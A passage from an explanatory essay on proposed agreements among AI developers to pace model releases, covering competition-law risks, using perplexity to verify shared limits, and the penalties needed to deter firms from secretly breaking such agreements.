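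A private agreement could also break competition law. If rivals agree to sell later or to offer less capable products, customers lose much as they do when companies fix prices, whatever the motive. The 2020 vaccine pledge was easier to defend because each company promised to meet a public regulator's standard and none agreed to hold back a vaccine that had met it. A law that sets the waiting period would avoid most of the difficulty, since each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors.

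Verification may be the hardest problem. In their essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to track progress toward the shared limits they proposed. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower scores are better. An inspector could run every company's model on the same secret text and compare the results.

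Tools and further training are often what make a model dangerous, and a good score for predicting text does not show what the model can do with them. The education writer Stephen Downes called the proposal in OpenAI's essay a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That seems too harsh, since the plan would require proof of safeguards at each step, but the essay did not specify the level of the first limit. In *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, The Information expected OpenAI to have difficulty getting every leading developer to agree on how to slow down.

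Developers would also need to trust that nobody was cheating. Suppose a firm that secretly broke an agreement gained about $6.5 million, the amount a firm saves in the running example by hurrying after a rival's launch. If inspectors had a one in two chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed $13 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. If they had a one in ten chance, it would have to exceed $65 million. The chance would probably be closer to one in ten if inspectors could not read internal messages or talk freely to employees.
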